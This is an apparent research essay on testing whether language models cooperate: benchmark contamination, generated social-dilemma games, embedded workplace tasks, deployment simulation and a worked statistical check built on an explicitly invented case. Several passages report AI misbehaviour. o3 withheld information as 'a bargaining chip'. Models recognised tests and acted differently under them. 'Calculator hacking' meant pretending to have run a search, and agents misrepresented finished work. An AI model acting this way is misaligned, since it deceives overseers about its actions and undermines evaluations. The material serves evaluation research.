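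Searching for the prompts and tagging the files would not sufficiently protect a cooperation test, even together. A search for the prompts would miss an article about how models played the game, and a tag would identify that article only if its writer had included one. Most of the existing literature on the prisoner's dilemma is untagged. Chen and colleagues also point out that a canary string can't stop a developer who wants to train on the test. Encrypting the published files protects better against accidental collection, but only until someone posts the key or a readable copy.

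### Generating new games

Software can produce new games from a template, a method called procedural generation. *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it in GAMA-Bench, a set of eight games with adjustable settings. One of them, the diner's dilemma, shows what a tester can vary and what has to stay the same.

A group of N people agree to split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. In the standard version there are ten diners. The cheap dish costs 10 points and gives 15 points of enjoyment, while the expensive one costs 20 and gives 20. Let p be the extra price of the expensive dish, here 10, and u the extra enjoyment, here 5. A diner who orders the expensive dish gets all of u but pays only p/N, so the game is a social dilemma only if

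p / N < u < p

In the standard version, 1 < 5 < 10. A diner who orders the expensive dish gains 5 − 1 = 4 points and lowers the score of each of the other nine by 1 point. Each diner ends with 15 − 10 = 5 points if everyone orders the cheap dish, and 20 − 20 = 0 if everyone orders the expensive one.

A tester can now vary four things:

- Payoffs. The software draws new values of p and u and rejects any that break the inequality.
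- Number of players. With only two diners, p/N rises to 5, the same as u. The temptation disappears even though no price has changed, so the software has to check the inequality again.
- Story. Ten teams split a computing bill equally, and each chooses standard or premium processing.
- Hidden structure. The prompt no longer lists the payoffs. The prices are in a rate card, the rule for splitting the bill is in a team agreement, and the value of premium processing is in the task description.

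The tester should also include versions that break the inequality on purpose. With ten players and p = 10, changing only u gives three different games:

| Extra benefit u | Best for the player | Best for the group | What choosing the cheap option suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cheap | Cheap | Nothing about cooperation |
| 5 | Expensive | Cheap | Cooperation |
| 12 | Expensive | Expensive | Habit or misunderstanding |

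A model that always chose the cheap option would have a perfect cooperation rate in the dilemma, and only the last version would show that it was ignoring the payoffs.

Games that satisfy the inequality can still differ in difficulty. When u is 5, a player who chooses the cheap option gives up 4 points and saves the others 9. When u is 9, the player gives up 8 points to save them 9, so most players would probably cooperate less. Two sets of games are comparable only if they contain a similar mix of these ratios. Doubling both p and u changes every number in the prompt but keeps the ratio the same.

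Huang and colleagues tested altered game settings only on GPT-3.5, an old model, with ten copies playing each other. The model handled the changes in five of the eight games. But in the public goods game it contributed similar amounts even when contributions earned nothing, so its apparent generosity depended little on the payoffs.

Another result looks more like memory. In a guessing game, the winner is the player whose number is closest to a given fraction of the group's average. The best-known version uses two thirds. Human volunteers guessed 36.73 on average in that version and 27.05 when the fraction was one half. GPT-3.5 averaged 34.59 for both fractions, as if it were playing the two-thirds version each time. But two averages that match to the second decimal could also be a reporting error.

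The researchers also had GPT-4 rewrite the prompts in four ways and checked by hand that the rules were unchanged, but scores varied widely, most of all in the diner's dilemma. GAMA-Bench gives higher scores for self-interested play in its social dilemmas, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's perfect score of 100 in the public goods game means it contributed nothing.

Squid Game, a benchmark by Chen, Zhang and Zhai, gets much of its novelty from having models play against each other. It put 52 models through six elimination rounds, 20 times over. In one round, the models write questions to stump each other, and in another they look for a safe path across a bridge by watching where earlier players fell. These rounds test abilities such as reasoning and following instructions, not cooperation.

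Models' overall pass rates had a correlation of only 0.37 with their Chatbot Arena scores. The researchers take this as a sign that static and dynamic tests measure largely separate abilities. Different tasks or noise could also explain the low correlation, so it isn't evidence that the older scores were inflated. On average, only 35 percent of the models survived the first round, so later rounds included far fewer models. A cooperation test that relied on changing opponents in this way would also need some fixed ones to keep results comparable from year to year.

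### Whether a new story makes a new test

The computing bill game is still the diner's dilemma, which is a prisoner's dilemma with more players. Chen, Zhang and Zhai make the general point that rewriting test items does not address solution patterns a model has already learned. Singh's *LeakScale* also found that the gains from leaked answers persisted after paraphrasing.

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), which tests models on video games, found that rewording can help counter memorization. In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, models scored higher when their output was closer to transcripts fans had posted online. This correlation disappeared after the researchers masked the names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason first. But they also found that training a model on Sokoban or Tetris improved its play in other games. Rewording may therefore remove the advantage of remembering a text without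 removing what a model has learned about a type of problem.

A tester should hide a game's resemblance to published games but leave clear who gains and who loses. If the model can't recognize the dilemma at all, the test may no longer measure cooperation, because cooperating means giving something up for others, which requires knowing that the choice affects them. If a model buys premium processing without realizing that the other teams pay most of the extra cost, its choice is weak evidence of its willingness to cooperate. The tester can check the model's understanding by asking it in a separate conversation how each option would affect the other teams, and can then report the cooperation rate separately for the games it understood.

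A better answer to the objection is to hold back whole types of situation. A tester could publish games about contributing to a pool and keep others secret, such as passing on a warning to one's own disadvantage or keeping a promise after the other side has already delivered. If a model improved on all of these, training on pool games alone could explain it only if that training had transferred very broadly. If it improved only on the pool games, the gain might be narrow, or the types might depend on different dispositions. Reference models that nobody has tuned can help interpret such a result, because they show how much cooperation normally differs between the types. The bigger limitation is that there are only so many types of social dilemma, the literature already covers many of them, and each is new only the first time it is used.

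### Dilemmas inside ordinary work

The other answer is to embed the dilemma in a job the model might do in practice. Suppose ten agents each have to prepare a sales forecast, and they share the computing bill. Premium processing would make the tested agent's forecast slightly better at the others' expense. The prompt doesn't mention a game or ask for a choice between two options, and the software records which kind of processing the agent uses. Kumar and colleagues studied a similar setup, in which simulated research teams worked on a shared budget.

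Embedding removes many of the cues that might give a test away, but it makes the result harder to interpret. The tester has to run the job both ways to confirm that the dilemma exists, because there is no temptation if premium processing doesn't improve the forecast. If the user has asked for the best possible forecast, an agent that pays for premium processing may just be doing its job, so the tester should state in the instructions how much weight to give the other teams' costs. A weaker model may choose the standard option by default without ever opening the rate card. Here, too, a version in which premium processing benefits the whole group would help separate cooperation from habit.

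Embedded tasks also take more time per decision. A ten-round match produces ten decisions from short prompts, while a forecasting job may take an agent an hour and produce one. A test could therefore use hundreds of generated games to measure the cooperation rate precisely and a few dozen embedded tasks to look for large discrepancies. With 50 independent tasks and a rate near 60 percent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a small gain would go unnoticed.

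### What secrecy costs outsiders

Few people can find the mistakes in a secret test. In June 2026, 19 months after announcing the FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of its problems. Only 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected set are public. Publishing all the problems might have revealed the errors sooner, but it would also have let every developer train on them.

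Cooperation tests need outside scrutiny at least as much, because their scores depend heavily on the scoring rules and the wording. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results. Testers can do much of this without revealing the games in use, by publishing the scoring rules, the model settings, the share of invalid replies and some retired games.

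Delayed publication can also make replication possible. Before the test, the tester publishes a digital fingerprint of the file containing all the games. After the round, the tester releases the file and the models' raw replies. Anyone can then confirm that the games are the original ones and run them again on the same versions of the models, if these are still available. Until the release, a few independent researchers could inspect the games under a confidentiality agreement.

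Deciding whether to publish the software that generates the games is harder. Other researchers could use it to check that every game is a dilemma, but developers could use it to produce unlimited training material. In Nie and colleagues' work, training on generated games carried over to larger ones, so a tester who publishes the generator should leave at least one type of game out of it.

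## How to compare test scores with deployed behavior

Secret and newly written games can show that a gain isn't limited to published games, but only measuring deployed behavior can show whether it extends beyond games. That measurement also gives dD, the change in deployed behavior, which is needed to calculate score inflation. The closest studies so far either compare games with simulated teamwork or use real conversations to forecast behavior other than cooperation.

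### What to count in real use

Agents at work can cooperate by leaving enough of a shared budget for others, passing on information and keeping agreements. Counting cooperative acts isn't enough, because an agent that nobody asks for help has no chance to refuse. As in a game, the measure should be a share of opportunities:

cooperation in use = opportunities where the agent cooperated / all opportunities

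| Behavior | What counts as an opportunity | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a budget | The agent could spend more than its task needs while other agents are short | A wasteful agent looks selfish |
| Passing on information | Another agent needs something that this agent has | Someone else may already have supplied it |
| Keeping agreements | An agreement is due, and breaking it would pay | The agent may have lost track of the agreement, or the user may have canceled it |

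A deployment measure should leave out any cooperation that the law or the agent's user forbids, such as keeping a price-fixing agreement with a competitor's agent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests for a related problem, in which agents carry out unauthorized requests from other agents.

### Whether games predict teamwork

The study by Kumar and colleagues is the most direct attempt to link game behavior to something like real work. It had 41 open-weight models play six games and then work in teams on four data analysis tasks: modeling animal populations, finding faults in sensor readings, predicting patients' responses to treatment, and mapping natural resources. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew what a correct report should contain. Four teams of two or three agents, all copies of the same model, worked one after another and drew on a shared computing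 budget. GPT-5.4-mini graded the reports on accuracy, quality and completeness.

The table shows how much grades differed, on a scale from 0 to 100, for models whose behavior in a game was one standard deviation higher. Brackets give 95 percent intervals. The estimates control for model size, whether the model reasons before answering, and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

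| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in a coordination game | +1.9 (0.8 to 3.0) | −3.9 (−6.5 to −1.3) | −9.6 (−14.6 to −4.5) |
| Larger withdrawals in a team production game | −2.3 (−2.8 to −1.7) | −16.2 (−17.6 to −14.8) | −23.2 (−25.4 to −21.0) |
| Taking more from a common resource | −6.5 (−8.2 to −4.7) | +65.1 (59.7 to 70.5) | +4.3 (−4.1 to 13.0) |
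| The same, when players can punish each other | +2.0 (0.1 to 3.9) | −52.0 (−57.8 to −46.4) | +31.1 (19.9 to 41.9) |
| Larger contributions to a public good | −5.2 (−7.0 to −3.4) | +15.1 (10.8 to 19.4) | −26.8 (−34.2 to −19.5) |
| Larger contributions toward a group target | +0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | +1.3 (1.0 to 1.5) | −2.3 (−2.7 to −1.9) |

Game behavior was clearly related to the grades, but more cooperative models did not consistently write better reports. Models that gave more in the public goods game, a true social dilemma, wrote less accurate and less complete reports, although GPT-5.4-mini rated their quality higher. The very large effects on quality in the two common resource games are hard to interpret separately because the games differ only in the punishment stage, and a model that takes a lot in one probably does so in the other. For a model one standard deviation higher in both, the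 estimates mostly cancel, leaving 65 − 52 = 13 points.

The two clearest links don't come from social dilemmas at all. In the coordination game, each of ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns

2 × lowest effort in the group − own effort

If the others all choose an effort of 10, a player who also chooses 10 earns 10 points, and one who chooses 9 earns 9. Nobody gains by holding back when the others choose high effort, so a model can do well by expecting them to choose it, even if it would not give anything up for them.

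In the team production game, models that withdrew more got lower grades on all three measures, and Kumar and colleagues treat larger withdrawals as a drain on the common pool. But players need to withdraw resources to produce anything. With the standard settings, both teams succeed if all ten players withdraw 6 units and fail if they all withdraw 5. The player also loses a point for each unit withdrawn. Withdrawing more is therefore the cooperative choice up to 6 units, and beyond that the player mainly wastes its own points. Withdrawal size, the most consistent predictor in the study, may partly reflect how well a model calculates.

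The intervals are probably too narrow. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of AI model and working conditions, but each AI model has only one set of game results, so the evidence about games comes from 41 cases. The published statistical model has no term for other consistent differences in report quality between AI models, so it treats dozens of results from the same AI model as independent.

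The shared budget may rarely have created a conflict either. It ranged from $0.50 to $10, and this twentyfold difference had no clear effect on any of the grades. The median model used about 131,000 tokens of input and 30,000 of output per run. At the prices the researchers set, that comes to

131 × $0.0005 + 30 × $0.003 = about $0.16

or less than a third of the smallest budget. Most teams could probably spend what they liked without leaving the others short. A better test of sharing would set the budget below what the teams would otherwise spend and record how much each one left for the next.

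Even a strong link between game scores and teamwork may not hold once developers tune models toward the games. Kumar and colleagues describe their result as a predictive association, not a causal one. Models that make an effort in the coordination game may write more accurate reports because the same training improved both. If a developer trains only the game behavior, the reports might not improve. Researchers could test this by tuning one model toward the six games and comparing its teamwork before and after. If game scores still predicted the tuned model's teamwork, they would be much more useful for judging a reported gain.

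### When helping costs nothing

Social dilemmas measure whether a model will give something up for others, but in many jobs helping a colleague requires almost no sacrifice. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether models help in such cases. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Agents could request and send information without penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers told every agent to maximize the whole system's revenue and cooperate with the others. Agents that followed the obvious policy of requesting what they needed, sending what others requested and submitting finished work would complete about 204 tasks.

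The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. If software sends all the requests, low output suggests that the agents aren't passing on information. If software answers all the requests, low output suggests that the agents don't ask for what they need or don't submit finished tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed, share of maximum (%) | With requests automated (%) | With answers automated (%) |
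|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 was capable of the task, since it did almost perfectly when software answered its requests. Its private notes may explain why it did so badly otherwise. About 39 percent of them contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". It had nothing to bargain for, because it would have lost nothing by sending the information and doing so would have raised the group's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes.

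The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. Without automation, it answered 95 percent of requests, and only 0.1 percent of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. Automating the requests should have made its job easier, but its output fell by two thirds. It also submitted only 61 percent of the tasks it could complete, down from 95 percent. The large number of automatic requests may have distracted it. If so, this setup doesn't separate unwillingness from other causes as well as the researchers intended.

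Yadav and colleagues found no relationship between output and general ability in the eight models they tested. They measured a correlation of 0.16, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current models.

In the study, DeepSeek-R1 completed 78 percent more tasks after the researchers spelled out the best policy, though it still answered only 57 percent of requests. Because agents can ask several holders for the same piece and need only one answer, a tester measuring deployed behavior should count unmet needs rather than unanswered requests.

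Small changes in working conditions also had large effects. When agents earned a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they sent, o3 completed 100 tasks instead of 34. To learn how agents will behave in its business, a company has to test them with the instructions and rewards it uses there.

### A test that made models look worse

OpenAI tested whether models respect warnings during their work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' test results with the models' behavior in similar situations from real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

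The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases but only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have affected how often they succeeded. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but 22.8 percent of the time when they thought they should resist malicious instructions hidden in the text. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, so other differences between the cases may account for part of the gap.

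OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help to rank models even when its scores are far from their actual behavior. A gain between two versions of a model is harder to interpret. If a test understates both versions' cooperation by 20 points, the difference between their scores is still accurate. But if the new version is only better at detecting that the test rewards cooperation, its score will rise even though it cooperates no more in real use.

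### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a way to estimate a new model's behavior before anyone uses it. Their method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message.
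2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior, measure how often it occurs, and record that rate as a forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

The last step makes the method especially valuable for judging test scores, because a forecast of deployed behavior can be checked against what the system actually does. A score on a fixed set of games doesn't give a specific enough prediction about real use to check.

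Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, such as inventing facts, lying about tool use and producing hateful content, but none was a failure to cooperate. For GPT-5.4, the researchers settled their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, though they had revised the forecasts after the release to make the simulation more realistic. The results for the earlier versions are retrospective.

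The researchers compared the simulation with difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of prohibited content across three releases.

| Changes from one model to the next | Simulation predicted the direction | Difficult prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
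| All changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The simulation did much better on the 13 large changes, but only four of them came from GPT-5.4, the only release with forecasts made before anyone saw the outcomes. Nobody can know in advance which changes will be large, so 74 percent is a better guide to how much one could have trusted a forecast at the time.

### Where the forecasts failed

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some categories are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the rates ranged from about 2 to more than 300 cases per 100,000 replies. Anyone who knows which categories are common and which are rare will get a high correlation without predicting any change.

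The published simulated and actual rates for GPT-5.4 have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88. Assuming that the rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the comparison, gives a correlation of about 0.87.

Williams and colleagues found the same thing with a more formal comparison. The simulation's predictions were closer than an assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories. They were no better overall, but they were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A cooperation test's forecast should therefore have to correlate with the outcome and also predict it better than the previous model's record does.

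The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any remaining difference had to come from the simulation and not from changes in what users asked. They found that the simulation caused most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

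### Whether a replay looks like a test

Replayed conversations give a model far fewer reasons to suspect a test than artificial scenarios do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified 5.12 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, nearly the same as the 5.38 percent for real conversations. For ordinary tests, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 percent, and GPT-5.2 identified all 299 transcripts from one of them, a prisoner's dilemma.

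A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it plays. In its reasoning during the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test, and it considered how it might be judged in only 0.33 percent of cases. The results don't show that recognizing the test changed its moves, but they do show that the model sharply distinguished the game from a normal conversation, which is a good reason to compare its score with its behavior in use.

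### Using public conversations

Outside testers can't normally get a developer's records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models write a new final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

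For three recent models, the estimated rates of misbehavior were off by a factor of about three on average. Over a larger set of models, estimated and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65. This accuracy is enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones. But Williams and colleagues found that WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better only 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

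The public data also worked badly for agents' behavior, which matters most here. In six categories related to agents' work, such as misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and hardly any involved long tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll call for newer public collections that include such tasks. To cover cooperation, a collection would also need exchanges between agents.

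### What a simulation of cooperation would need

Deployment simulation regenerates one reply to one human user, but cooperation usually develops over many exchanges, so a small difference in a single reply can have a large effect over time. Suppose one model honors 95 percent of its agreements and another honors 90 percent, and a partner leaves after the first broken agreement. The first model has a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of still having its partner after 20 agreements, compared with 12 percent (0.90^20) for the second.

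A longer simulation would have to let the partner react. OpenAI has worked on a similar problem with its coding agent, Codex, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the replies of the agent's tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the imitating model had none of these resources and 49.5 percent when it had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

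OpenAI now uses the method for agents' work. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks before releasing the model. Imitating another company's agent would be harder than imitating a tool, because the other agent has its own instructions, private information and memory of past dealings. A tester could start with cases where both agents belong to the same company, because that company can supply both agents' records.

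The sample should consist of moments when the agent had an opportunity to cooperate, since a random sample of all messages would contain few of them. For instance, the replay could stop just after a colleague's agent has asked for a file, or just before a payment is due under an agreement. Graders would also need to see what each agent knew at that point, because an agent can't pass on a warning it never received.

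In a replay, the new model inherits relationships that the old model built. If the old model broke its agreements, the partner may already be suspicious, and the new model's replies will partly reflect that. A tester can measure how much error the simulation adds by replaying the old model's records with the old model itself, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. To see the effect of inherited relationships, the tester would also have to simulate some relationships from the beginning.

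After the release, a company that wants to measure dD should run the old and new versions during the same weeks, with the same instructions, and assign jobs to them at random. Comparing this month's records with last month's isn't enough. In OpenAI's data, the rate of misbehavior in a typical category varied more during one model's time in use than it changed from that model to the next, partly because the models' instructions were updated. The company should also assign each version to whole teams of agents instead of individual agents, because a partner that one version has let down may treat the other version differently too.

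Such a comparison needs a lot of data if failures are rare. Suppose the old version breaks 1 percent of its agreements and the new one breaks 0.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the company would need about 4,700 independent agreements for each version, and more if the same agents deal with each other repeatedly. A large company whose agents place orders all day might collect enough data in a few weeks, but a smaller one could detect only much larger changes.

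## A worked check of a claimed gain in cooperation

Few buyers can observe thousands of real agreements before choosing a model, but many could test the old and new versions on fresh games and realistic tasks. The following case shows how much they could learn from these tests. The developer, the models and all the results are invented.

A developer reports that its new model cooperates in 81 percent of decisions in 20 published games, up from 52 percent for the previous version. An outside checker runs both versions on 20 fresh games and on 200 tasks that resemble the model's intended work, such as sharing a computing budget with other agents.

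| Measure | Old version (%) | New version (%) | Change (points) | 95% interval | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 published games | 52 | 81 | 29 | 22 to 36 | |
| 20 fresh games | 50 | 62 | 12 | 5 to 19 | 12/29 = 0.41 |
| 200 realistic tasks | 47 | 50 | 3 | −3 to 9 | 3/29 = 0.10 |

Transfer is the share of the published gain that carries over to other tests. About two fifths of the gain appears on the fresh games and a tenth on the realistic tasks. The size of the published gain isn't suspicious in itself, since cooperation rose by 28 points between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash in Affonso's tests.

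### How precise the changes are

The checker first calculates the change in each game separately. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 15 points in both sets of games. The standard error of each average change is then

15 / √20 = 3.4 points

The published gain exceeds the fresh one by 29 − 12 = 17 points. Since both gains are uncertain, the standard error of this gap is

√(3.4² + 3.4²) = 4.7 points

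and its 95 percent interval is 17 ± 1.96 × 4.7, or roughly 8 to 26 points.

Each version attempts each realistic task once and either cooperates or doesn't, so the change on a single task is −100, 0 or +100 points. Suppose the new version cooperates on 23 tasks where the old one didn't, fails to cooperate on 17 where the old one did, and matches it on the other 160. The average gain is 3 points, and the changes have a standard deviation of about 45 points. The standard error is 45/√200 = 3.2 points, which gives an interval of about −3 to 9.

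These results rule out an equal rise in cooperation on all three measures, because the gain on the published games exceeds the gain on the tasks by 26 points, with an interval of 17 to 35. The new version probably learned something beyond the published games, since the interval for the fresh games excludes zero. But the results don't show that behavior on the tasks stayed the same, because a gain of 8 points or a small decline would also fit the data. They also don't clearly show that the gain on the fresh games failed to carry over to the tasks, since the interval for the 9-point difference between those two gains runs from about 0 to 18.

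The transfer ratios are even less certain than the changes. Their intervals are about 0.2 to 0.7 for the fresh games and −0.1 to 0.3 for the tasks, so a claim such as "41 percent of the gain is real" would be far too precise.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) offers two useful ways to report a small or missing change. The first is the smallest change that a test would detect 80 percent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or about 9 points for the 200 tasks. Detecting a true gain of 3 points as reliably would take about 1,760 tasks. The second is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90 percent interval. Here the interval is −2 to 8, so the range is −8 to 8, and the checker can say that any change on the tasks was probably smaller than about 8 points.

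Kaplan also compares each model with itself, where the true difference is zero. On questions about self-interest, the 95 percent interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 model configurations, the number expected by chance. The checker could do the same by running the old version on the tasks twice.

### Why the game is the unit of analysis

Suppose each version played each fresh game 100 times. The 2,000 runs per version would not be independent evidence about games in general, because the 100 runs of each game share the same payoffs and story. Repeating a game measures cooperation in that game more precisely but doesn't show how a different game would turn out. Treating all the runs as independent would therefore wrongly reduce the standard error of the change from 3.4 points to 1.6.

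*New Report* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second need a wider uncertainty interval. A developer who claims only that cooperation rose on these 20 games can use the narrower interval, but anyone who compares published games with fresh ones is treating both sets as samples and needs the wider one.

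*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows why extra runs soon stop helping. Results vary between questions partly because the questions really differ and partly because the model's answers vary randomly, and more runs reduce only the random part. With 100 runs per fresh game, random variation accounts for at most 49 of the total variance of 225 (15²). Even unlimited runs would lower the standard error only from 3.4 to 3.0 points, whereas doubling the number of games would lower it to 2.4.

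The 20 games also have to be distinct. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a model's score on 100 mathematics problems varied from one random selection to another. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The usual formula multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between variants of the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. If each set in the invented case consisted of five basic games in four versions, and the changes in cooperation were as closely correlated, the variance would be 3.2 times as large. Twenty games would then be worth about six, and the interval for the 17-point gap would widen to between 0 and 34.

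The assumed spread of 15 points matters just as much. If it were above about 27 points, the interval for the gap would include zero. In Affonso's results, cooperation has standard deviations of 31 to 39 points across the matches of most frontier models. Those figures describe levels across different games and opponents, and the change within a game should vary less, but the checker still has to calculate the spread from actual results. If the developer publishes only the two averages, the checker needs to rerun the published games.

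Better matching can make the comparison more precise. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, suggest pairing each audit question with the exam question it is meant to check. The checker could likewise write each fresh game to match a published one, with the same number of players and a similar temptation to defect. If the changes within pairs had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the gap would narrow to 10–24 points.

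### Other explanations for the differences

The fresh games may simply be harder to cooperate in. The old version provides some reassurance, because it cooperated about equally often on both sets. The 17-point gap already allows for the small difference at the start:

(81 − 62) − (52 − 50) = 17

But Koretz and Béguin warn that audit questions introduced after coaching has begun can miss inflation that has already occurred. If the developer had tuned the old version too, 17 points would understate how much of the score is specific to the published games.

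Even if the two sets have equal starting rates, a real change may affect them differently, for example because their stories differ. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a dilemma as sharing between friends raises cooperation by 31 points compared with a business setting with the same payoffs. The estimate is based on earlier studies' published rates, after a cautious 30 percent reduction in the effect. If the new version reacts more strongly to friendly stories, and the published games contain more of them, its gain would be larger on those games. Using the same mix of stories in both sets would test this.

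The checker can also cause a change on purpose, as Kaplan did by training models on known amounts of harmful advice. A simpler option is to tell the old version to give other agents' costs the same weight as its own. If this raises cooperation by about 20 points on all three measures, insensitive games or tasks are a less likely explanation. An instruction may not affect a model as training does, but a measure that doesn't respond to a direct instruction is a poor audit test.

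A ceiling on the published games, like the one several models reached in *The Memory Curse*, would make the gap look smaller than it is. If half of the published games are at 100 percent, the 29 points understate the change there, and the true transfer is lower than 0.41. Converting the averages to a bell-curve scale, which partly corrects for this, lowers the two transfer figures slightly, to 0.37 and 0.09. A ceiling could explain the gap only if it affected the fresh games. An average of 50 percent could come from ten games at 100 percent and ten at zero, so the checker should look at each game separately.

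Choosing among versions could explain part of the gap. If the developer picked the best of ten equally cooperative candidates, and their rates on any one game had a standard deviation of 15 points, the winner would lead by about 5 points on average on the published games and lose that lead on fresh ones. One such choice would not explain a 17-point gap, though several rounds might. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) compares repeatedly choosing methods that suit a benchmark to overusing a validation set, the data developers use to compare versions during training.

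The realistic tasks may also be too different from the games. *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains* (Koretz and Hamilton, 2003) points out that even a meaningful gain is unlikely to carry over fully to a second test designed for a different purpose. Koretz and Hamilton therefore consider a simple comparison useful only when the difference is very large. A transfer of 0.10 is low, but nobody knows what figure to expect after a genuine improvement in cooperation. Kumar and colleagues found that games predicted some aspects of teamwork, which suggests that the two are related but doesn't show how closely their changes should match.

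Whether that difference excuses the low transfer depends on what the developer claimed. If the developer said only that the model cooperates more in games, weak results on office tasks don't contradict the claim. If it said that the model is a more cooperative colleague, the office tasks are closer than the games to the behavior it claimed.

Finally, the three tests may have used different settings. Kaplan trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice gave the desired answer to questions about self-interest 30 points less often than the other version. With reasoning on, the gap was only about 1 point. Cooperation results may not follow the same pattern, but a developer who tested games without reasoning and a checker who tested tasks with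 reasoning could get very different results from the same model. The checker should use the settings planned for real use in every test.

### Separating contamination from tuning

None of these comparisons shows how the published score rose. Even the 12-point gain on fresh games could come partly from contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model on reworded equivalents of half the problems in a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but stayed flat on a related benchmark, though the model scored near chance there. Fresh games built from familiar templates can have a similar problem, which *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls distributional contamination.

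The checker should first ask whether the two versions share a pretrained base model. If they do, pretraining can't explain the difference, so the gain must come from later training, the choice of version or a change in settings. The later training could still have included the games by accident.

If the base models differ, the dates of the games can help distinguish contamination from tuning. Suppose eight of the 20 games appeared after the developer finished collecting the new model's pretraining data. A much larger gain on the 12 older games would suggest contamination during pretraining, while equal gains on the older and newer games would suggest tuning. With so few games, however, the two gains would have to differ by more than about 13 points to be convincing evidence of contamination.

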